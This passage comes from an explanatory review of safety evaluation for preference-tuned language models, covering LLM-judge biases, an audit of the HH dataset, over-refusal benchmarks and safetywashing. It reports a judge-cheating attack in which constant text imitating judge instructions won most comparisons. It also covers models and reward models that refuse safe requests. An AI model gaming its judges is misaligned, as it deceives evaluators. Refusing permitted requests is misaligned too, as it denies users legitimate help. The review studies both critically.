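The choice of data for supervised fine-tuning mattered more than DPO. Before DPO, the safest and least safe of the three models were 6.7 points apart, more than DPO added to any of them. Across a larger group of models, dataset size was the best predictor of scores on all three parts of SOS-Bench, followed by the variety of prompts. Instruction following improved the most with more data. Arena-Hard scores didn't follow dataset size in the same way. The trends were similar but weaker when Feuer and colleagues added Mistral-7B models. The effect of data is another reason to keep it fixed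 when comparing algorithms.

### Long responses and empty ones

The 63% loss for short responses suggests that the judge favored length, but the edits also removed helpful tips and code comments, which may explain some of the loss. People favor length too. In Pasch's data, responses one standard deviation longer had a win rate about 8 points higher, after adjusting for which models were competing and whether they refused. Standard refusals are short, so a preference for length counts against them.

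Length bias varies between judges. Ulurmak and Kurban report that older judges preferred longer responses regardless of quality, and that this bias is partly corrected in newer judges, some of which penalize filler. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found length bias in all but one, Skywork.

A model can also get a very high win rate without helping anyone. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues answered every prompt with the same irrelevant text, which imitated the formatting of the judge's instructions to confuse it. This text got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. It was a deliberate attack on the judge, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a text.

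Some tricks fail to raise the score a judge gives. When Feuer and colleagues added references to a model's responses to make them look more authoritative, the score fell by almost half, and GPT-4o mini's output often described the references as unnecessary.

### What tests of newer judges have added

The judges in these experiments are now old, so the 96% and 13% figures describe how LLM judges behaved in 2024. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) provides a partial update, using Arena-Hard 2.0 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Yorke kept two models' responses fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. In one version, the judge had to prefer the more accurate response, even if the other was more helpful, and treat helpfulness and safety as constraints.

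Under the new criteria, the total score fell by only 0.49 points on a scale of 0 to 100, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.90 to a rise of 0.95. But the result changed on 26.9% of individual prompts, for example from a win to a tie. Much of that is noise, because running the judge again with the same instructions changed the result on about 20% of prompts. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the total by only 0.18 points but changed the result on 38.3% of prompts.

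A stable total can therefore hide many changed verdicts, including some about dangerous requests. Yorke's experiment can't show whether this happens, because all 500 prompts were about coding or mathematics, where a safety constraint rarely applies. The experiment also has no correct answers to check the verdicts against and doesn't repeat the deliberate-flaw test, so it leaves open whether GPT-4.1 would still penalize sarcasm more than errors.

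### Length control, safety criteria and human votes

Defenders of win rates can point to several improvements in how judges work, but only some of these bear on harm.

**Length-controlled scores.** Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced the best-known correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). They fit a statistical model to the judge's verdicts:

probability of a win = σ( model effect + length effect + prompt effect )

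The length effect depends on how much longer one response is than the other, and the prompt effect depends on how difficult the prompt is. Setting the length effect to zero and recalculating the win rate estimates how the model would do if both responses were equally long. This adjustment raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length control makes a win rate a better measure of preference, but it doesn't make the judge consider harm. It may slightly help refusals by removing the penalty for being short, though that penalty was a small part of the problem in Pasch's data. After adjusting for length and other factors, ethical refusals still had a win rate 37 points lower than ordinary answers.

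**Explicit safety criteria.** Telling the judge to consider safety makes the win rate partly a measure of harm, provided that the test includes prompts where harm is possible. In the opening example, if a new instruction makes the judge choose refusals on 80% of the harmful prompts, the refusing method's win rate rises from 49.2% to 65.4%. But as with SimPER's win rate, wins on benign prompts can still offset losses on harmful ones in the overall rate, so a paper has to report results on harmful prompts separately, even with a good judge.

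Written criteria can make judges more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had a judge write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers, which substantially reduced shifts in its standards. But a consistent judge may still not follow someone else's definition of harm. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they mostly kept their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their built-in one.

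Judges also recognize some harms more reliably than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found them fairly reliable on violent content but unreliable on financial advice. Surface features, especially apologetic language, can also flip a judge's safety preferences by up to 98%, according to an earlier finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). A method that only teaches a model to apologize might therefore look safer.

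Small changes to a judge's criteria can also matter. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found natural-looking edits that passed benchmark checks but cut the judge's accuracy on harmlessness outside the benchmark by up to 27.9%. Models trained on that judge's labels picked up the distortion.

Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 between Arena-Hard and HELM, a broad collection of tests with known answers. Agreement with Chatbot Arena's human votes is good evidence that a judge measures what voters like. For measuring harm, it could be a drawback, because a judge that matched those voters perfectly would also match their dislike of refusals.

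People's behavior after a refusal shows the same dislike. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared real conversations in which a model refused a risky prompt with others in which the same model answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. People may also prefer a false answer to none. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals.

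Users are often good judges of whether a response helped them, but it can also hurt other people. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a convincing scam email may vote for the result, while the person who later receives the email doesn't get to vote on it.

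## What the helpful-and-harmless data can teach and test

The crowdworkers behind Anthropic's 2022 HH data judged harm directly, in separate conversations, unlike users who vote on a chatbot's responses. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports that as of October 2026 the dataset had more than 28,000 downloads a month and that people had trained over 500 public reward models on it. How far the dataset can support a safety claim depends on what the crowdworkers compared and chose.

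### How crowdworkers made the two halves

Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In the helpfulness conversations, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming conversations, they tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as plan a bank robbery or use toxic language, and picked the *more harmful* response. The researchers then reversed the red-teaming labels, so the response the crowdworker passed over counts as preferred.

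Bai and colleagues let the crowdworkers define harm, hoping that varied conversations and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. At first, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by the quality of their writing, and didn't filter them by how well their labels agreed with anyone else's. They dropped comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference, and weighted the rest equally.

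| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several responses, chosen by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

Harmlessness comparisons make up only about 27% of the data. In nearly all of them, a crowdworker who was red-teaming chose between two responses from the starting model, which had never been through RLHF. The researchers kept collecting helpfulness comparisons as their models improved, but they collected hardly any new red-teaming ones.

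### What Bai and colleagues warned about

Each conversation continues from the chosen response, so helpfulness conversations tend to get better with each turn and red-teaming conversations tend to get worse. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they write that it is "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior".

Many of the researchers' own early RLHF models gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A model can probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognizing harmful requests and replying with something like "I can't answer that", which is easier than learning to be helpful.

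A better response would explain why the request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues call a model that does this a "hostage negotiator" and say their data made this behaviour very hard to learn. After the first turn, a model can learn what to avoid from the red-teaming comparisons, but they contain no examples of sophisticated responses to harmful requests.

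Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. For future datasets, Bai and colleagues recommend that crowdworkers pick the best response instead of the worst. But when they tried this early on, some crowdworkers found it confusing to provoke harmful responses while picking the least harmful one, and often made mistakes.

### What the preferred responses contain

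Chehbouni and colleagues audited the data to see what these choices had produced. They read 400 conversations from the harmless half to develop categories. Then they took a random tenth of that half, about 4,200 conversations, and labelled by hand the response that the dataset marks as preferred in each.

| Category | Share of preferred responses | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful |
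| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Produces nonsense, repeats the request, or fails to understand it |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request, or expresses harmful opinions about a group |

In one pair, the user claims to be a detective with no leads in a murder case and wants to frame a homeless man who is already in jail. The dispreferred response suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. The preferred response asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose from instead. A crowdworker could reasonably find the dispreferred response worse, so the label is correct as a comparison. But the preferred response is also harmful, and nothing in the dataset marks it as harmful.

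How much this matters depends on how researchers use the pair. The DPO loss uses only the difference between the two responses, so in principle a model can still learn from the detective pair that one response is worse. However, the usual recipe first trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, including the question about homeless friends. The preferred responses are also the baseline in the DPO paper's dialogue test and the many tests copied from it. If the audit's percentages hold for the test prompts, a model that wins a comparison on a red-teaming prompt has usually beaten a response that was either harmful or confused, which is weak evidence that the model is safe.

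The prompts vary as much as the responses. Some crowdworkers asked about violent crimes and bestiality, while others asked what the model would write in alphabet soup or whether time flows only forward. The dataset doesn't label severity, so comparisons of responses to trivial questions count as much as comparisons of responses about violence.

Other datasets have some of the same problems. According to the audit, about 45% of the preferred responses in BeaverTails are harmful, almost the same share as in the HH data. But BeaverTails has safety labels, so researchers can find and remove the harmful responses. Users of the HH data would have to label the responses first.

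The sampling error in the audit is small, at most about 1.5 percentage points for each share, but the labels involve a lot of judgment. The auditors labelled the conversations themselves, with one person per conversation. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, the agreement score (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was only 0.50. Given how common each category was, this means the two labels matched roughly 70% of the time. For example, one annotator found a lukewarm comment about Black Lives Matter harmful, and another found it acceptable.

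The totals changed much less, from 162 to 170 harmful responses and from 54 to 60 acceptable ones. The second set of counts adds up to 413 instead of 400, so at least one figure must be wrong. These discrepancies don't change the audit's main finding, because even if a third of the "harmful" labels were mistaken, 29% of the preferred responses would still be harmful.

### What small models learned from the data

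Chehbouni and colleagues then used DPO to train three small models on different versions of the data. They chose older models that hadn't had extensive safety training, so that any change in safety would come from the HH data. One version contained only the helpful half, another contained everything, and a third left out the roughly 6,700 examples whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

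They tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts as well as the 200 unsafe ones mentioned earlier. The safe prompts contain words or phrases that might make a model refuse by mistake. Each model responded to every prompt 25 times. The table gives the percentage of responses that were refusals, first for safe prompts and then for unsafe ones.

| Base model | Helpful half only | Full data | Full data without identity terms |
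|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 23.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16.0 / 44.2 | 17.2 / 39.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 62.5 | 21.4 / 59.3 |

Adding the harmless half of the data made the models refuse about half of the unsafe prompts, but also between 16% and 34% of the safe ones. Without it, they almost never refused anything.

Some of these refusals look more like confusion than caution. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full data responded with an apology and a statement that it didn't understand the question. Its response to a question about replicating the atomic bombs dropped on Japan was that it wasn't sure what the user meant. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful half. The models may have learned to imitate failures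 of this kind, which make up 44.5% of the preferred responses in the harmless half.

The measurement found refusals by searching for key phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it counts a failure to understand as a safe refusal and misses refusals in unexpected words. It also counts any other response to a safe prompt as helpful, even nonsense. The audit's second test, which doesn't rely on key phrases, measured the chance that a model would produce something toxic at least once in 25 attempts when given a prompt with toxic text. For GPT-2, the chance was 54% after training on the helpful half of the data and 16% after training on the full data. For the other two models, the figures were 65% and 44% for one and 60% and 49% for the other. So the harmless half did make the models less toxic, although failing to understand the question would also keep a model from producing toxic text.

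The refusals also varied by identity group. Chehbouni and colleagues took 25 safe prompts about discrimination and inserted each of the 50 identity terms in turn. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". This roughly matches the training data, where words like "young" and "old" are more common in the helpful half and "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless half. When the researchers removed the examples with identity terms, refusals of these safe prompts fell for almost every group.

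A method paper that reported only refusals of unsafe prompts would present the full-data models as a large improvement in safety. It would miss that GPT-2 now refused to answer most harmless questions about some groups of people. These models are small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would do the same.

### One loss and one score for both halves

When researchers train on the full data, both halves go into a single loss:

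L = 0.73 × L_helpful + 0.27 × L_harmless

Suppose a new algorithm lowers the helpful part of the loss by 0.04 and raises the harmless part by 0.03. The total falls by about 0.02. A paper could then truthfully report a better fit to the "helpful and harmless" data, even though the fit to the harmless part got worse. A win rate over mixed prompts can also hide worse results on the harmlessness prompts.

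In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, for example, Pant (2025) trained OPT-350M on the HH data in three ways and tested each model on 50 prompts from each half.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| Imitation training | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| Imitation training, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

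Pant writes in the abstract that the last model "outperforms all others across all metrics". It has the best average, but imitation training alone scored higher on harmlessness. DPO alone raised the average by nine points, while harmlessness fell by six. These differences in harmlessness are only two or three prompts out of 50, so they could easily be noise, but the results don't support the claim that adding DPO made the model safer. Readers can check the abstract's claim because Pant reports helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

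Even these two columns are not fully separate, because the same reward model scored all the responses. Its training data also included the HH data. A response to a harmful prompt counted as harmless if it scored at least −3, and a response to an ordinary prompt counted as helpful if it scored above −2. Empty and irrelevant responses tend to get very low scores, so the test could count an empty response to a question about murder as harmful.

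Many recent papers merge the halves at the judging stage, as SimPER did. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) both ask the judge which response is "more helpful and harmless". *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) improves on this by defining each quality for the judge and calling harmlessness "strictly required". It also counts a win only if the judge picks the same response regardless of the order in which the two are shown, but the judge still gives one verdict per pair that covers both qualities.

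Descriptions of the data have also become less accurate. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) says that annotators judged the preferred response in each pair "more helpful and less harmful", and that the conversations cover everyday tasks such as coding and creative writing. No crowdworker made that combined judgment, and about a quarter of the comparisons come from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful responses. A reader who relied on this description would expect the preferred responses to be much safer than the audit found.

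The proportions of helpful and harmless examples also vary between papers. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the training set has 35,908 harmless examples and 34,873 helpful ones, so harmless examples make up 51% of the data instead of 27%. Two papers can therefore both report a result "on HH" while giving harm very different weights, though this paper also runs experiments on each subset separately as well as on both together.

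Even when the halves are kept apart, a high harmlessness score is little evidence that a model is useful, since a model that refused everything would presumably score close to 100%. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained models at Google on the harmless half alone and had a judge decide whether each response was harmless, which is a proper test-set measurement of harm. For the largest of three models, standard RLHF raised the share of harmless responses from 75.5% to 96.6%. The smallest model also reached 96.6%, but it won only 6% of comparisons on a separate helpfulness dataset, where the largest won 63%. These results fit Bai and colleagues' view that harmlessness is the easier half to learn.

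Other papers use the HH data for purposes that have little to do with harm. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 papers, fewer than half of them about safety. Only 16 used the HH data, eight for safety and eight to test an optimization method. The survey relied on Google Scholar's relevance ranking, which tends to favour older and highly cited papers, so it could have missed newer uses. A more recent example, *LSC-DPO* (2026), follows the DPO paper's test on HH data and also chooses settings on a separate part of the data before its main test on AlpacaEval 2, which is a reasonable way to develop an algorithm.

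### Is the trade-off a product of the data?

About half of the papers in the survey mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or an "alignment tax". Chehbouni and colleagues object that these papers treat the trade-off as an unavoidable consequence of safety, when it may partly come from poor data and oversimplified objectives. Researchers still present the trade-off this way. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) states that human values conflict, and cites Bai and colleagues for this claim. Its model takes instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", with weights that always add up to 100%, so a user can't request more of one without requesting less of the other.

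Some requests, such as the question in the Safe RLHF paper about becoming a serial killer, create a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that no dataset can remove. A question about terminating a contract involves no such conflict, because answering it is both helpful and harmless. A model that refuses to answer it has misclassified a safe question as dangerous.

The HH data make this mistake easy to learn. Every conversation in the harmless half is an attempt to provoke harm, so that half contains few cases where refusing would be wrong. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on one half at a time and found that each did far worse than chance on the other half, which means it systematically preferred the wrong response. Tanwar and Atanasova also trained reward models on each half separately. Those trained on the harmless half preferred the refusal for 98.7% of the XSTest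 prompts that a model should refuse, but preferred the answer for only 5.8% of those that it should answer. Always preferring the refusal would score 100% and 0%, so these models had learned something very close to that rule.

Training on both halves should teach a model when to refuse, but the halves also cover different subjects. Chehbouni and colleagues found that typical topics in the helpful half were cooking, history and holidays, while the harmless half had more slurs and crime. A model can therefore get most of the training pairs right by recognizing the topic, without learning what makes a request dangerous. This would explain why GPT-2 refused so many safe questions that mentioned particular groups.

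The audit's experiment gives only mixed support for the idea that better data would reduce the trade-off. If the identity terms were causing unnecessary refusals, removing the examples that contain them should have lowered refusals of safe prompts and left refusals of unsafe prompts roughly unchanged. For OPT, refusals of safe prompts did fall slightly more than refusals of unsafe ones, by 4.5 points against 3.2. For GPT-2, both fell by similar amounts, 10.6 and 12.1 points, so the model mostly just refused less overall. Pythia got slightly worse on both. The removed examples probably included some that taught the models to refuse hateful requests, and Chehbouni and colleagues say they didn't intend this version as an improved dataset.

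Tanwar and Atanasova found that the two halves of the HH data interfere with each other in reward models trained on both. Of the test items that at least one model trained on a single half got right, the mixed models got an average of only 57% right for helpfulness and 62% for harmlessness. Nearly half of the neurons most associated with helpfulness were also among those most associated with harmlessness. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into the mixed model from the helpful model and from the harmless model pushed its behaviour in opposite directions. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that the two goals compete inside the model. But all 54 of their reward models were trained on the HH data, so the competition could come from the goals themselves or from these particular examples. The models were also small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families.

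Model size seems to affect how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness loss ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest reward model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for their largest, with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. This result is hard to reconcile with a fixed conflict between values, which should affect models of every size.

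Other work also suggests that the trade-off can be small. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) learned the two preferences separately, added them to a model in adjustable amounts, and found only mild trade-offs. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) argues that helpfulness and harmlessness are not zero-sum and that developers should establish harmlessness first, then maximize helpfulness.

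Still, the trade-off also appears with other data. SafeDPO trains on separate safety labels, but its models refused many more harmless requests than *Suan*'s did. Chehbouni and colleagues are probably right that the HH data make the trade-off worse, but their evidence doesn't show how much of it would disappear with better data.

A more direct test would keep the prompts in the harmless half, replace the confused and harmful preferred responses with good ones, and add safe prompts on the same subjects. If a model trained on these data refused as many dangerous requests and fewer safe ones, the difference would be due to the data. The audit didn't include this experiment. Without something like it, a method paper that trains only on HH data can't show whether a loss of helpfulness comes from safety or from the dataset.

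## Is a higher safety score a gain in safety?

Counting harmful responses avoids many of the problems with win rates and mixed data, but a lower count can have several causes. The new algorithm may have made the model better at recognizing and avoiding harm. Or the model may be refusing more requests of every kind, its general ability may have changed, or the new algorithm may have had better data or more careful tuning than the old one.

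### Refusing more of everything

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so researchers also test for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

XSTest groups its safe prompts by common reasons for mistaken refusals and includes unsafe prompts for contrast. One group uses words that also have a violent meaning, such as "execute" in "execute a plan". *XSTest* (2023), the paper that introduced the test, attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to certain words rather than the whole request. A version of Llama 2 tested in the paper wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question meaningless.

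*OR-Bench* (2024) generates prompts of this kind automatically and at a much larger scale. It counts a refusal as over-refusal if the model could have given a safe and plausible answer. In one borderline case, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The benchmark includes a hard set of over a thousand safe prompts and a separate set of toxic ones.

A test of whether a model refuses unsafe prompts and answers safe ones should make the two kinds of prompts as similar as possible, because a model can otherwise tell them apart by topic. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) builds some of its unsafe prompts by taking a safe prompt and removing or changing whatever made it safe. A model that reacts only to alarming words will treat both versions the same way.

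### A model that refused 85% of toxic prompts

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) reports both sides. Its method is meant to produce preference labels that outsiders can check. A language model first records simple facts about each prompt and response, such as the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules then turn these facts into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which response is preferred.

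Lyu and Rahmani used DPO to train Gemma-4-12B on 465 pairs labelled in this way, and repeated the training with five random seeds. On OR-Bench, the resulting models refused an average of 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts and 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. In 373 of the training pairs, the preferred response was a helpful answer and the other was an unjustified refusal, so a model can have a high rate of over-refusal even after training on pairs that mostly favour answering. The main experiment covers only one labelling method, and Lyu and Rahmani don't claim that the method improved either rate.

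A second experiment compared these labels with labels from the same language model acting directly as a judge. The two methods disagreed on 93 of 443 pairs.

| Labels used for training | Toxic prompts refused | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 85.0% | 40.5% |
| LLM judge | 84.8% | 45.6% |

The two models showed no detectable difference on toxic prompts, but on harmless prompts they differed by 5.1 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5). Testing only toxic prompts would have missed this difference. The interval covers only variation between training runs, and the rule-based method selected all the pairs, so the result doesn't show that written rules are better in general.

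Lyu and Rahmani warn that refusal is different from semantic safety, meaning that a response's content is safe. Their detector searches the first 400 characters for set patterns. It would miss dangerous content that comes after an opening refusal, as in Beaver-v1's response about murder weapons. It would also count a response that offers a safe alternative to a toxic request as a failure to refuse. A lower refusal rate on harmless prompts doesn't show that the answers were useful either, because about 70% of these responses hit the 200-token limit and nobody checked whether they were complete or helpful.

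Other refusal detectors have similar problems. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), some Anthropic models responded to unsafe prompts by directing users to support resources. They didn't comply with the harmful requests, but a classifier gave them low refusal rates because they didn't plainly refuse. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses a classifier that labels refusal and harm separately, which is better, but its harm label also covers responses that merely repeat the request.

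### Better judgment or more caution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can separate a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones from its general willingness to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, calculate two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

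H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes better between unsafe and safe requests. A lower c means it tends more towards refusing requests of either kind.

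Three hypothetical models with the same d′ show how much this matters.

| Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 5% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 88% | 20% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| 96% | 40% | 2.0 | −0.7 |

On a test with only unsafe requests, the first model fails to refuse 36% of them, the second 12%, and the third 4%. The third model is no better than the first at distinguishing dangerous requests from safe ones, although the drop looks like a large gain in safety.

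By the same calculation, GPT-2's d′ stayed at about 0.7 when Chehbouni and colleagues removed training examples with identity terms, although the model refused fewer prompts of both kinds. In Lyu and Rahmani's comparison, d′ was about 1.28 for the model with rule-based labels and 1.14 for the model with the judge's labels, so the first model distinguished the requests slightly better.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly, asking for clarification or refusing. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusal than when it emphasized answering. After allowing for the other factors, the type of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in c but only 8% of the variation in d′. The three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence about them is limited.

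An instruction in the system prompt can make a model refuse more often without any training, so the old model with a cautious system prompt is a useful baseline for a method paper. If it does as well as the new model on both safe and unsafe requests, the new algorithm hasn't added much.

A single score can reward a model for labeling everything unsafe, even when the test includes safe examples. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examines R-Judge, which tests whether a model can identify unsafe records of an AI agent's actions. About 53% of the records are unsafe. The main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

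Some scores give no credit for refusing everything. *PurpCode* (2025), which trains models to write safer code, includes a test of harmless programming requests where a response counts only if the model doesn't refuse and its code is secure. QCRI's *XS Test* instead adds up the harmless requests a model accepts and the harmful ones it refuses. On the full set of 450 XSTest prompts, that kind of score would give 44% to a model that always refuses and 56% to one that never does. As with any average, reporting the two rates separately is better.

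### General ability and safetywashing

More capable models might score higher on a safety benchmark simply because they understand the questions better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this might happen. The title refers to presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

They first gathered the scores of 26 chat models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same mean and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores along which the models differed most. Each model's position on that scale is its capability score:

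capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

B is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model i, and PC₁ is the list of weights. The resulting capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

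| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, scored by an LLM judge | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human votes between two models | 0.62 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting known attacks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
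| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with general ability and with the computing power used in training.

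The study's figure of "around half" depends on which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks. The study includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use it in experiments on supervising advanced AI, but few people would treat a high GPQA score as evidence that a chatbot is safe. The sample is also small, at 26 models. With that many models, a correlation of 0.4 (the study's cutoff for "low") has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.7, even if the models are independent. And a high correlation doesn't prove that greater ability raises the safety score, since companies that build stronger models may also do more safety training.

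For method papers, the criticism applies mainly to preference measures. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena scores correlate strongly with ability, so a higher score on either could mean only that the assistant is more capable. The jailbreak tests don't have this problem, because their correlations with ability were weak and negative, between −0.28 and −0.43.

A model can score as safer on harmful requests because it has become less capable. If it can no longer write working code, it can't write working malware, and a judge may mark its broken attempt as harmless. This may partly explain SafeDPO's low harm rates for Gemma-2.

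Method papers usually control partly for ability by applying the new algorithm and the baseline to the same base model. This removes large differences in ability, such as those between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one. Ren and colleagues think researchers can't rely on this practice, because later papers often drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but the control is still useful in papers that apply it. A bigger limitation is that training itself changes ability. Models trained with SimPO and SimPER from the same Llama model scored almost 20 points apart on school mathematics.

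### What later studies found about ability

Later studies suggest that a safety benchmark's relationship with ability can depend on how the benchmark is scored. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, across 20 models. R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, which is the share of safe records that the model recognizes as safe, had a correlation of 0.16, even though it was calculated from the same responses.

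Their early results also show that a small sample can mislead. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 with the first nine models but fell to 0.16 as they added more. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with 18 models.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It grouped benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal, and checked whether those in each group ranked the models in a similar order. For safety, the agreement was often weak. This doesn't prove that any of the benchmarks is invalid, because they may define a concept in different but reasonable ways. But a method that raises the score on one refusal benchmark won't necessarily raise the score on another.

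Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had found the same split within BBQ. Scores had a correlation with ability of −0.37 on its ambiguous questions and 0.77 on questions that contain enough information to answer. A company that reports only BBQ accuracy may be reporting its model's reading comprehension.

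### Four algorithms on the same data

A new algorithm can also look safer because the model was trained on better data. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, changing only the preference labels made a large difference, and in the SOS-Bench experiments, supervised fine-tuning data mattered more than DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares datasets while holding DPO training fixed, and finds that a small, carefully chosen mixture beats larger individual datasets on a range of benchmarks.

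*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compares four algorithms trained on the same data: PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs, and ORPO combines preference learning with imitation. All four started from the same LLaMA-7B model, already trained to follow instructions. The training data were about 9,700 general instructions and 10,800 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe response.

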